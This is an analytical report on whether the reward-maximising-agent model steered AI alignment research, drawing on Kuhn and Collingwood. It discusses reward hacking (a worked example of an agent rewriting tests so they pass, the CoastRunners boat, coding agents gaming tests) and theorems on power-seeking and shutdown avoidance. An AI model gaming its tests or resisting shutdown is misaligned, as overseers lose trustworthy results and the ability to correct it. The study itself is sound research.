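# Kuhn's paradigms and AI alignment research: does the model of a reward-maximising agent decide which failures are studied?

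## Kuhn on how a science chooses its problems, and the reward-maximising agent

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and the distinct ways these systems go wrong, called failure modes. Much of its theory grew out of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and the training process uses the reward to adjust the program. This makes it easy to picture an AI system as an agent that chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most total reward, a picture this report calls the reward-maximiser model. Some well-known failure modes follow almost directly from the model. Such an agent might find a way to score highly without doing its task, or it might take control of the scoring.

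In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists in a settled field work on the problems that their shared commitments let them state, and pass over most others. His account raises the question of whether alignment researchers have studied the failures that a reward-maximising agent would show, and neglected others, because they had that agent in mind. The account may not fit alignment, since philosophers have criticised Kuhn heavily and alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, his word for a field without agreed foundations.

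### What makes a problem a puzzle

In *The Route to Normal Science*, an early chapter of the book, Kuhn defined normal science as research based on past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as its foundation. He called these achievements paradigms. They were impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave those followers plenty to do. Newton's *Opticks* is one of his examples.

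In a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn remarked on how little normal research aims at novelty. When Coulomb measured the force of electrical attraction, his result surprised no one, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it. Researchers doing this kind of work expect a certain answer but don't yet know what apparatus and mathematics they need to reach it. Kuhn therefore compared the problems of normal science to jigsaws and crosswords, and he meant the comparison fairly strictly.

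For Kuhn, a puzzle must have an assured solution. Trying to fit together pieces taken at random from two different jigsaw boxes is not a puzzle in his sense, because even the cleverest person may fail, so the task does not test skill. Whether a problem is a puzzle does not depend on its importance. Kuhn wrote that pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution.

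A puzzle also needs rules that limit what counts as a solution and how the solver may reach it. A child who scatters jigsaw pieces on a plain background may make a better picture than the one on the box, but to solve the jigsaw she has to use all the pieces, plain side down, and fit them together without force. Similarly, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light has to do more than attach numbers to spectral lines. She has to show from optical theory that those numbers are wavelengths, and if she cannot, her colleagues may conclude that she has measured nothing. The same restriction applies to theory. For much of the eighteenth century, astronomers failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, which in Kuhn's view would have replaced the old puzzle with a new one.

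These two conditions explain how a community comes to accept some problems and reject others. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm gives scientists a criterion for choosing problems that they can assume are soluble as long as they take the paradigm for granted. To a large extent, these are the only problems they accept as scientific. They reject the rest, including problems that used to be standard, as metaphysical, as another discipline's concern, or as too troublesome to be worth the time. Kuhn's most important point for alignment is that a paradigm can even "insulate the community from those socially important problems" that nobody can reduce to puzzle form, because scientists cannot state them using the community's concepts and instruments.

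That sentence is not quite a complaint, because Kuhn thought that such problems could be a distraction. He thought normal science moves fast because its practitioners concentrate on questions that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from answering. In the chapter after *The Route to Normal Science* he described normal research as an attempt to force nature into a fairly inflexible box, and he said that phenomena which do not fit the box often go unseen. He defended this restriction on the grounds that scientists who attend to a small range of esoteric problems investigate some part of nature in otherwise unimaginable depth, and that the restrictions loosen once the paradigm stops working well. So if the reward-maximiser model did narrow alignment research, a follower of Kuhn might reply that narrowing is how a field makes progress. The reply is weaker for a field that exists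 to prevent harm, where a neglected failure can do damage in the meantime. In a remark about how professions form, Kuhn himself set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because those fields exist mainly to meet an external social need.

### Boyle's corpuscles

Kuhn's clearest example of a belief that gave scientists problems to study comes from the seventeenth century. After about 1630, and especially after Descartes, most physical scientists assumed that the universe consists of microscopic corpuscles, whose shape, size, motion and interaction explain everything in nature. This assumption determined what they thought existed, what counted as an explanation, and much of what they worked on. The chemist Robert Boyle, for example, paid particular attention to reactions that could be seen as transmutations, the change of one substance into another. If every chemical change is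 a rearrangement of corpuscles, these reactions show the rearrangement most plainly. A chemist who didn't believe in corpuscles could have performed the same reactions, but would have lacked Boyle's reason for caring about them.

The study of collisions shows a closer connection. Corpuscles with no attractive or repulsive powers can affect each other only by touching, so anyone who held the corpuscular view needed to know how a collision changes the motion of two particles. Descartes posed this problem and offered a first solution. Huygens, Wren and Wallis took it further, partly by experimenting with colliding pendulum bobs, and Newton built their results into his laws of motion. Kuhn concluded that the corpuscular paradigm had produced both a new problem and a large part of its solution.

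Kuhn found a drawback to the same commitment in the history of electricity. So long as investigators thought of electricity as a vapour-like stream of particles that could act only by contact, their theory did not allow for what physicists now call charging by induction, in which a charged body alters the distribution of charge in a nearby object without touching it. They sometimes observed the effect but attributed it to electrical "atmospheres" or to the leakages that occur in any laboratory. By the 1740s Newton's success had made attraction at a distance respectable, and electricians could then recognise induction as a phenomenon in its own right. Until then, a shared belief had led them to dismiss the evidence as a nuisance. Boyle's belief drew him towards certain reactions, but nothing in the example indicates that it hid any others from him.

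### Exemplars and pre-paradigm schools

Kuhn used "paradigm" in more than one sense, which matters when asking whether a field has one. He tried to separate the senses in a 1969 postscript. In the key passage, reproduced in Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*, the word means either the whole constellation of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares, or one element of it, the concrete puzzle-solutions that serve as models for others. He introduced the word "exemplar" for the narrower sense. According to Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kuhn later regretted having stretched "paradigm" to cover an entire tradition.

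An exemplar is a solved problem that a community treats as the pattern for posing and solving others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives it three functions: it suggests new puzzles, it suggests ways of attacking them, and it is the standard for judging a proposed solution. Kuhn stressed how scientists acquire their exemplars. Students of mechanics learn what "force" means mainly by working through problems, rather than from the textbook definition, and the problems they later set themselves resemble the ones they practised on. They may never be able to state the rules they follow. Kuhn told of an investigator who asked an eminent chemist and a distinguished physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Each answered from the problems he was used to solving. The chemist said yes, because helium behaves like a molecule in the theory of gases, and the physicist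 said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum.

The worked examples that newcomers learn from and later papers imitate are therefore better evidence of the reward-maximiser model's influence than what alignment researchers say they believe. A researcher might deny believing that AI systems maximise reward and still base new problems on earlier ones that assumed it.

Before a field has a paradigm, competing schools argue about its foundations. In optics before Newton, some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, while others thought it was a modification of the medium between the body and the eye. Each school stressed the phenomena that its own theory explained best. Electrical research was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century. One group treated attraction and the generation of electricity by friction as fundamental, and put off studying conduction for as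 long as it could. Another thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, so it studied conduction first. Several members of this second group tried to bottle the fluid, and their efforts led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. A group can therefore neglect a topic for theoretical reasons even when no paradigm governs the whole field. Even if alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, the reward-maximiser model could have had this effect within one school.

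### Anomalies and what scientists do with them

Kuhn called a result an anomaly when it differed from what the paradigm led its users to expect. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, he argued that a discovery begins when someone recognises an anomaly. This is difficult because standard laboratory tests rely on assumptions of their own.

Kuhn's best illustration is the discovery of oxygen. In the 1770s chemists routinely tested the "goodness" of air by mixing two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shaking the mixture over water and measuring what was left. They knew from experience that ordinary air left one volume and expected foul air or any other gas to leave more. Priestley and Lavoisier each ran the test on oxygen, found a residue close to one volume, and took the gas for air. Only much later, and partly by accident, did Priestley try other proportions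 and find that four times as much nitric oxide left almost no residue. Kuhn wrote that in relying on the standard test, Priestley had also committed himself to the view that no gas could behave as oxygen did.

Nuclear fission went unrecognised for a related reason. Physicists and chemists who bombarded uranium expected to make elements near the top of the periodic table, so they chose chemical tests aimed mainly at those elements. It took almost five years of repeated investigation before Hahn and Strassmann reluctantly reported that one product seemed to be barium. A test for a particular AI failure can mislead in the same way. If researchers build it on the assumption that systems go wrong by chasing reward, a system that goes wrong in another way may pass, or may register as a mild case of the failure they expected.

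Scientists rarely count even a recognised anomaly against a theory. Kuhn argues in *The Response to Crisis* that even a persistent anomaly does not always bring on a crisis, because scientists can set it aside for later work. For sixty years Newton's theory yielded only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. Mathematicians went on trusting the theory, and in 1750 Clairaut proved them right by showing that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. Astronomers also set aside a discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and Newtonian prediction, but that one disappeared only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Almost any puzzle is a counterexample from some other point of view. Copernicus, for example, saw counterexamples where most of Ptolemy's other successors had seen puzzles about fitting the theory to observation.

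A crisis begins when an anomaly comes to seem more than another puzzle. Kuhn doubted that any general rule determines when this happens, but he listed some circumstances that contribute. The anomaly may call a fundamental generalisation into question, obstruct something of practical importance (calendar design, in Copernicus's day), or remain unsolved for a very long time. Researchers then produce competing modifications of the paradigm until they no longer agree on what it is. Some crises end when normal science solves the problem after all. In others, the community leaves the problem to a later generation. The rest end with a new candidate for paradigm and a fight over whether to accept it. Kuhn held that scientists never abandon a paradigm unless they have a candidate to replace it.

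### Questions and their presuppositions

Kuhn's evidence is historical, but a logical point that the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood made in 1940 gives a sharper way of asking whether a problem depends on a particular model. A presupposition, in this sense, is whatever someone must assume before they can ask a given question. Anyone who asks "What is that thing for?" must presuppose that the thing is for something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), he held that the question would not arise without any presuppositions.

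A question can rest on a chain of presuppositions. Ketner (1973), in *An Emendation of R. G. Collingwood's Doctrine of Absolute Presuppositions*, gives the example of an archaeologist who asks whether a mark means "man". Her question presupposes that the mark means something. That presupposition answers an earlier question, whether the mark belongs to this piece of writing, which in turn presupposes that what she has found is writing. If the scratches turn out to be accidental, her question about "man" lapses rather than being answered no. She could still say the words, but on Ketner's reading of Collingwood they would be odd, because the conditions for asking the question are missing.

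Collingwood also held that a presupposition can give rise to questions without being true or believed. Scientists often reason usefully from assumptions they know to be false. Defenders of the reward-maximiser model can likewise say that they adopted it for the sake of argument, and evidence that real systems are not reward-maximisers would not show that their questions were pointless. But this also means that a false model can determine what people ask even if nobody fully believes it.

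He distinguished between relative and absolute presuppositions. A doctor who prescribes aspirin to make a patient sweat makes the relative presupposition that aspirin has that effect, which later research might overturn. She also makes the absolute presupposition that a cause is something one can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent its effect, and she could not question that without undermining the practice of medicine. Alignment researchers can test the reward-maximiser model with the ordinary methods of their field if they treat it as a relative presupposition, but if it is closer to an absolute one, they will have trouble even seeing it as something to test.

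### The reward-maximising agent

The model has a precise mathematical form. Divide time into steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent is in some situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, the number r_t. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps situations to actions; in a modern system the policy is the trained neural network. Because rewards may arrive at different times, the theory weights them by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The sum of the discounted rewards is the return. Chance affects what happens, so a policy's score is its average, or expected, return:

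J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and Σ for the sum over all the steps. The reward-maximising agent follows whichever policy makes J(π) largest.

Suppose an agent has three steps to write a program. It gets 10 points when a set of automatic tests passes, and 2 points for each step it spends tidying the layout of existing code. Three of its possible policies are to write the program properly, which takes all three steps; to tidy throughout; and to open the test file and change the tests so that they always pass, which takes two steps and ends the task.

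| Policy | r_0 | r_1 | r_2 | Return if γ = 0.9 | Return if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Tidy the layout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.42 | 3.5 |
| Alter the tests | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

With γ at 0.9, writing the program earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and tidying earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. A less patient agent, with γ at 0.5, does better by tidying. If the agent with γ at 0.9 finishes the program in only six attempts out of ten, its expected return from trying falls to 0.6 × 8.1 = 4.86, and tidying is better for it too.

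Altering the tests beats both at either discount factor. The designer wanted a working program, but J(π) contains no term for what the designer wanted. Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming: the agent gets a high score in a way that its designers did not intend. It is also very close to a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. The model defines the problem, which is to change the rewards or the environment until the best policy is the one the designer wanted. It also supplies the test of a solution, which is to work out J(π) again. This small case is easy to solve. With a 5-point deduction for touching the test file, altering the tests brings 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, well below 8.1. For a system that acts in the open world, nobody has a list of all the policies, and it is much less clear whether a solution always exists.

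### Three claims that are often run together

"The agent is trained to maximise reward" is a common sentence, and it can express three different claims.

Calling a model a reward-maximising agent can mean that training selects for reward, which is a claim about the training process. In the simplest methods, training raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers the probability of actions that led to low reward, over a very large number of repetitions. The claim is true of reinforcement learning more or less by construction, but most large language models first learn to predict text, so much of what they do does not come from reward.

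The sentence can also mean that the trained system has reward, or something very like it, as its goal, and picks actions for the reward it expects from them. This claim about what training produces is the reward-maximiser model proper, and it does not follow from the claim about the process. Suppose the agent in the example never has access to the test file during training and learns to write working programs. Its goal may be to write working programs, to pass tests, or to get the points themselves. All three goals lead to the same actions in training and earn the same 8.1, so the training record can't be used to tell them apart. They lead to different actions once the agent can change the test file. Researchers disagree about which of these goals real systems acquire, if they acquire anything as definite as a goal.

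On a third reading, the sentence means that reward represents what people want. This is a claim about how well the number the designers chose matches their purpose, and the table shows it failing. An agent can pursue reward perfectly and still serve its designer badly. A badly chosen reward may also do no harm, if the trained system never comes to pursue it and has picked up a more decent habit instead.

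Worries about different failures depend on different claims about reward. Anyone who worries that a system will seize the source of its reward assumes that the system pursues reward. Someone who worries that careless scoring will lead training to reinforce a bad habit needs to assume only that training selects for reward and that reward differs from what people want. A critic who shows that trained systems do not pursue reward therefore weakens the first worry but not the second. Much of the argument over whether "the reward picture" misled the field depends on which of these claims the speaker has in mind.

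### The thesis in a weak and a strong form

In its weak form, the thesis is that alignment researchers get some of their problems from the reward-maximiser model, as Boyle got ideas for reactions from his belief in corpuscles. This is very likely true, because any picture that a group shares will make some questions look natural. The main question is therefore how many of the field's problems arose this way, and which ones.

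The strong form of the thesis is that the model of a reward-maximising agent keeps researchers from asking about other problems. Kuhn's remark about insulation suggests this, as does the history of electrical induction. Collingwood's logic supports it less than one might expect, because he showed that every question needs a presupposition, but not that a person who makes one presupposition cannot make another. A researcher who asks whether a system will seize its reward must suppose that it pursues reward, and one who asks what character a language model has adopted in a conversation must suppose that it adopts characters. The same researcher can suppose both, perhaps at different times. For the strong thesis to hold, something social or practical must turn researchers away from the question about characters. Reviewers might find it vague, tests might be unable to measure an answer, or researchers'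 training might never have raised such a question.

A lack of research on a failure is also poor evidence for the strong thesis, because researchers may have left it unstudied for reasons unrelated to the model. The systems that show the failure may not have existed yet, the problem may have been too hard, or nobody may have been willing to pay for the work. To support the thesis, a case needs a failure that people could have studied at the time, and some sign that they passed it over because it did not fit the model of a reward-maximising agent.

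Four questions, put to each case in turn, help to keep these possibilities apart.

1. Did the model produce the problem? Descartes came to the problem of collisions through the corpuscular view, and one can follow the steps. A researcher who starts from a reward function and derives a failure from it has done something similar. If the problem came from an accident, an unexpected experimental result or another discipline, then even the weak thesis fails for that case.

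2. Could researchers have stated the problem without it? Collingwood's chains are useful here. "Will the agent seize its reward?" presupposes that the agent pursues reward. That is one answer to the question "What does the agent pursue?", which presupposes only that it pursues something. A researcher can drop reward and keep the idea of an agent with a goal, or she can drop the goal too. The further back along the chain a problem still makes sense, the less it owes to the reward-maximiser model.

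3. When results went against the model, did researchers absorb them or count them against it? Absorbing a result is not a fault in itself, as Clairaut's success shows. It becomes suspicious when each new result needs its own adjustment and the adjustments do not fit together. What matters is whether anybody said beforehand what the model led them to expect, since otherwise there was no expectation for the result to violate.

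4. Who studied what the model left out? Kuhn observed that scientists often relegate a rejected problem to another science, and such problems sometimes come back. Chemists after Lavoisier stopped expecting their theories to explain why substances have the colours and other qualities they do, and in the twentieth century, with quantum mechanics, they took the question up again. If people inside alignment research studied the failures that do not fit the model, using the field's own money and venues, the strong thesis is in trouble. If economists or political scientists studied them and alignment researchers took no notice, it looks a good deal better.

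## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016: a list of failures derived from a reward function

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which appeared in June 2016, is the nearest thing alignment research has to a founding exemplar. It listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They chose problems they thought were "ready for experimentation today" and suggested experiments for each.

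The paper solved none of the five problems, so it is not an exemplar in Kuhn's strict sense. It is more like the exercises at the end of a textbook chapter, from which Kuhn thought students learn much of their science. Newcomers did learn from it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls it "the landmark paper" and repeats the list, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces safety with the paper's imaginary cleaning robot.

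Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents into three kinds by their relation to the objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximise. In reinforcement learning this is the expected return, J(π). The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to evaluate it often enough. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly because it has learned from too little experience or the wrong kind.

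### The five problems

A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, but the reward function omits a vase in the robot's path. A reward-maximising robot will knock the vase over if that saves even a little time. The designer can deduct points for breaking the vase, but she can't list everything a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of negative side effects. It arises because whatever the reward function omits is worth nothing to a maximiser. People could state a version of the problem without the model of a reward-maximising agent, since any machine that follows incomplete instructions can cause side effects. Amodei and colleagues compared them to negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on outsiders. The model adds a reason to expect the damage to be systematic.

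Reward hacking is closer to the model of a reward-maximising agent. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up might make messes to clean. Amodei and colleagues gave several causes, including sensors that show only part of the room, bugs in complicated software, and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. But some of their examples involve no such agent. An evolutionary search for a circuit that keeps time produced a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still. Such failures require only an imperfect score and a process that selects for it. Only wireheading, in which an agent tampers with whatever computes its reward, is hard to explain unless the agent pursues reward itself.

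"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also argued that cases of reward hacking have general causes, so general methods might prevent them. This answered an obvious objection, that each case is just one designer's mistake and not a subject for machine learning research. In Kuhn's terms, the argument turned separate anecdotes into a class of puzzles.

Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when its behaviour takes too long to evaluate fully every time. Ideally the robot's reward would depend on what its user would think after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues framed this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but must do well on all of them. As a first experiment,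 they suggested showing the reward in a random tenth of episodes. The reward-maximiser model adds the assumption that a true reward exists and that the only difficulty is the time and effort needed to determine it. Without that assumption, the problem is that of a manager who cannot check all of her staff's work, though she might also doubt whether her own judgement was the right standard.

The problem of safe exploration presupposes reinforcement learning, but only as a training method. An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions whose results it can't predict. For example, a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. A system that learns only from recorded text doesn't face this problem. The danger comes from the robot not knowing what its actions will do, whether or not its goal is reward. Researchers had worked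 on the problem for years before 2016, and some of their remedies changed the quantity that the agent maximises, for instance from the average return to the worst-case return.

Distributional shift has almost nothing to do with the model of a reward-maximising agent. It happens when a system is used in situations unlike those it trained on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used speech recognition as its main example. A recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often remains confident in its wrong answers. It does not maximise a reward or act in the world. Most of the methods that Amodei and colleagues discussed for this problem came from statistics and econometrics.

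So the model of a reward-maximising agent accounts for some of the list, but mostly through its objective function. Apart from wireheading, none of the five problems requires a trained system to have reward as its goal.

### What the authors set aside

Amodei and colleagues chose not to discuss superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, because they thought such scenarios were unnecessary to the argument and likely to lead to imprecise speculation. They gave only a line each to privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse, transparency and policy, which other researchers were already studying.

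The second group resembles the problems that Kuhn says scientists hand to another discipline, and it anticipates a later split between research on safety and research on ethics. But the authors wrote that these topics had "both urgency and great promise", and nothing suggests that they thought them unscientific. The first group fits the strong thesis badly, because it includes the failure that the reward-maximiser model suggests most readily, a superintelligence that pursues the wrong objective. The authors left it out because they chose problems on which someone could run an experiment soon. That criterion is also Kuhnian, but it doesn't depend on any model of an agent.

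*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) "are not the only possible paradigms" for AI, and says it uses these two because they are enough to illustrate the problems. In Collingwood's terms, its reliance on them is a relative presupposition. Others later widened the list of problems without having to reject it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that in 2022 Hendrycks and colleagues included monitoring and effects on whole systems under safety.

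### The boat race

The best-known illustration of the list appeared six months later. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

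Clark and Amodei linked the result to *Concrete Problems* and suggested remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and adding human feedback. As a teaching example, the case had three advantages over the cleaning robot: it had really happened, the score measured exactly how well the agent maximised its reward, and anyone who watched the boat burn could see that the score was the wrong goal. The AI Incident Database catalogued it, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses it to teach students about value alignment.

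DeepMind (2020) changed the story slightly in retelling it, describing the points for hitting blocks as a shaping reward (an extra reward meant to make a task easier to learn) that "changed the optimal policy to going in circles". Clark and Amodei had reported what one trained agent did and what it scored, but had not shown that circling was the best possible policy. The retelling describes the boat in terms of the reward-maximiser model, although explaining the result requires assuming only that training selected for points and that points differed from what the designers wanted.

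One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, instead blamed the boat's behaviour on online learning, in which a system learns from its own continuing play. Online learning is less stable than learning from a fixed set of records, and on this view alignment researchers should have studied that instability rather than the supposed agency of reinforcement learners. This is plausibly a question that the standard account hid. The two explanations are compatible, though, because the scoring rule made the lagoon worth finding and online play allowed the agent to find it. An agent trained on records of human races would probably never have gone there, and OpenAI's first suggested remedy was to learn from human demonstrations.

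### From the vase to a theorem about power

The side-effects problem led to a longer chain of work that closely resembles what Kuhn called puzzle-solving. Amodei and colleagues had suggested an impact penalty, which deducts reward when the agent changes its environment, but change is hard to define. If the penalty measures how far the world has moved from its starting state, the agent will try to prevent all change, including change caused by people. If it measures the difference from what would have happened had the agent done nothing, someone must define "doing nothing". A robot carrying a heavy box will drop it if it suddenly does nothing.

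Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli on a penalty that they called attainable utility preservation. As he explained in 2021 on the podcast AXRP, it deducts points when an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, which the researchers generate at random. In simplified form, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

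Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s, Q_i measures how well the agent could still achieve random goal i after that action, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the quickest route to a target pushes a box permanently into a corner and earns 10 points, while a detour around the box earns 9. If pushing the box changes the agent's average ability by 4 and the detour doesn't change it, then with λ at 0.5 the quick route is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and the agent takes the detour. Turner's experiments included a box like this, and the penalty had no term specific to boxes. In later tests in larger environments, the penalty needed only one random goal.

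Each version of the penalty produced new puzzles. In one, from a paper by Victoria Krakovna, an agent opens a door on its way out of a house, and unless it closes the door, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Turner's penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the penalty discourages the agent from closing the door. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted would fix this, but then an agent that cured cancer might have a reason to cause deaths to offset the lives it had saved. Turner told his interviewer that he did not yet have a clean solution. These are puzzles in Kuhn's sense because everyone involved could agree on the test cases and on what would count as a solution.

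The penalty raised the question of why preserving an agent's ability to achieve random goals should protect anything that people care about. Turner said that he had no formal answer in 2019, and that he wrote his next paper to find one. That paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), became the best-known formal argument that AI systems will seek power. Turner and his colleagues defined the power of a state as, roughly, the average return that an optimal agent could get from there across many possible reward functions, and then examined how often seeking power is optimal.

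Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, or settled in room A, B or C. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward chooses the state with reward 4, so it accepts being switched off in 6 of the 24 assignments and avoids it in the other 18. The theorem generalises this count. If one set of final states contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

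The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent sees its current state fully and follows an optimal policy. The environment must also have the right symmetries, so that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller. The conclusion about shutdown follows from the main result about final states, which concerns average reward over unlimited time and corresponds to a discount factor of 1. "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements, each counted equally, although designers do not pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are not fully observable and that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expected the main conclusions to generalise. They also wrote that they did not understand when power-seeking policies would take power from others.

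"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers an agent with one narrow task and a vase in its way, and the agent breaks the vase to maximise its reward. According to Turner and colleagues, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options open. The two results can both be right, because Turner and colleagues' theorem counts across all rearrangements of the rewards rather than considering a single task. What a reward-maximiser is predicted to do therefore depends greatly on which reward one has in mind.

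Turner came to doubt the frame. In the 2021 interview he said that objective maximisation seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting what people want from a very capable AI. He thought that almost all objectives would lead a strong maximiser to catastrophe, and that humans are not well described as maximisers anyway. He was also less enthusiastic about impact penalties as a safeguard for powerful systems, because competing companies would be tempted to loosen them. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* dropped the requirements of full observability and optimality, on the grounds that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. A small change of wording in the first paper suggests the same doubt. The conference version discussed agents that seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". A later revision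 has "their objectives", which no longer implies that an agent adopts the reward its designers wrote.

Turner was blunter in 2024, when he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the idea of reinforcement learning as reward maximisation had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". This is very direct testimony for the thesis, since Turner is saying that the model determined which problem he studied. Some commenters thought he had overcorrected, because programs that search ahead through possible moves do optimise reward directly. Another disputed that the field had missed the alternative, and recalled people describing reinforcement learning since 2016 as simply making rewarded behaviour more likely. If that memory is accurate, the model influenced what Turner worked on even though people around him knew of the other view.

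The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the theorem from outside in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. To justify fears of catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that the theorem does not establish this. He mentions that many such arguments also assume that AI systems are well described as optimising goals, but he doesn't rest his case on that point.

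Language models have changed the original side-effects problem as well. In a talk called *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind recalled worrying, around 2015, that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it did not know that anyone valued it. Now, she said, one can ask Gemini, Google's language model, and it knows. She now worries about the optimisation target: a system may know what people would dislike and still act against it, because training did not make that knowledge part of its objective. This is closer to the 2016 argument than her earlier worry was, because the robot in *Concrete Problems* broke the vase when its reward gave no weight to vases, and knowing their value would not have stopped it.

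### A definition of reward hacking

For its first six years reward hacking was a family of examples without a formal definition. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied one. Take two reward functions, such as a proxy that training uses and the true reward that the designer cares about, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns they assign. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

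J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. Their example is again a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy rewards only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy but the owner prefers the second, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no two sets of rooms produce such a reversal. But reversals become possible once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the attic earns 1 from both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning it with probability 0.9 and always cleaning the kitchen earns, on average, 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues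 proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not training would ever come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues said that this conservatism weakens what one can conclude about practice. The definition also assumes less than the reward-maximiser model does. It counts any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward as optimisation. They therefore showed that the problem can be stated precisely without the more disputed part of the model, the assumption that the trained system wants reward.

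### Specification gaming in coding agents

Researchers can check the 2016 list against coding agents, which are widely used systems built from language models that write and run software. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, with automatic tests supplying the reward. An agent can pass the tests without doing the job, as in the example of the altered test file.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found reward hacking in all three proprietary coding agents they examined, even on problems with clear instructions. It was far more common on ambiguous problems, though they had only 9 of those, compared with 145 clear ones. Across a wider range of models, they found no significant trend over time.

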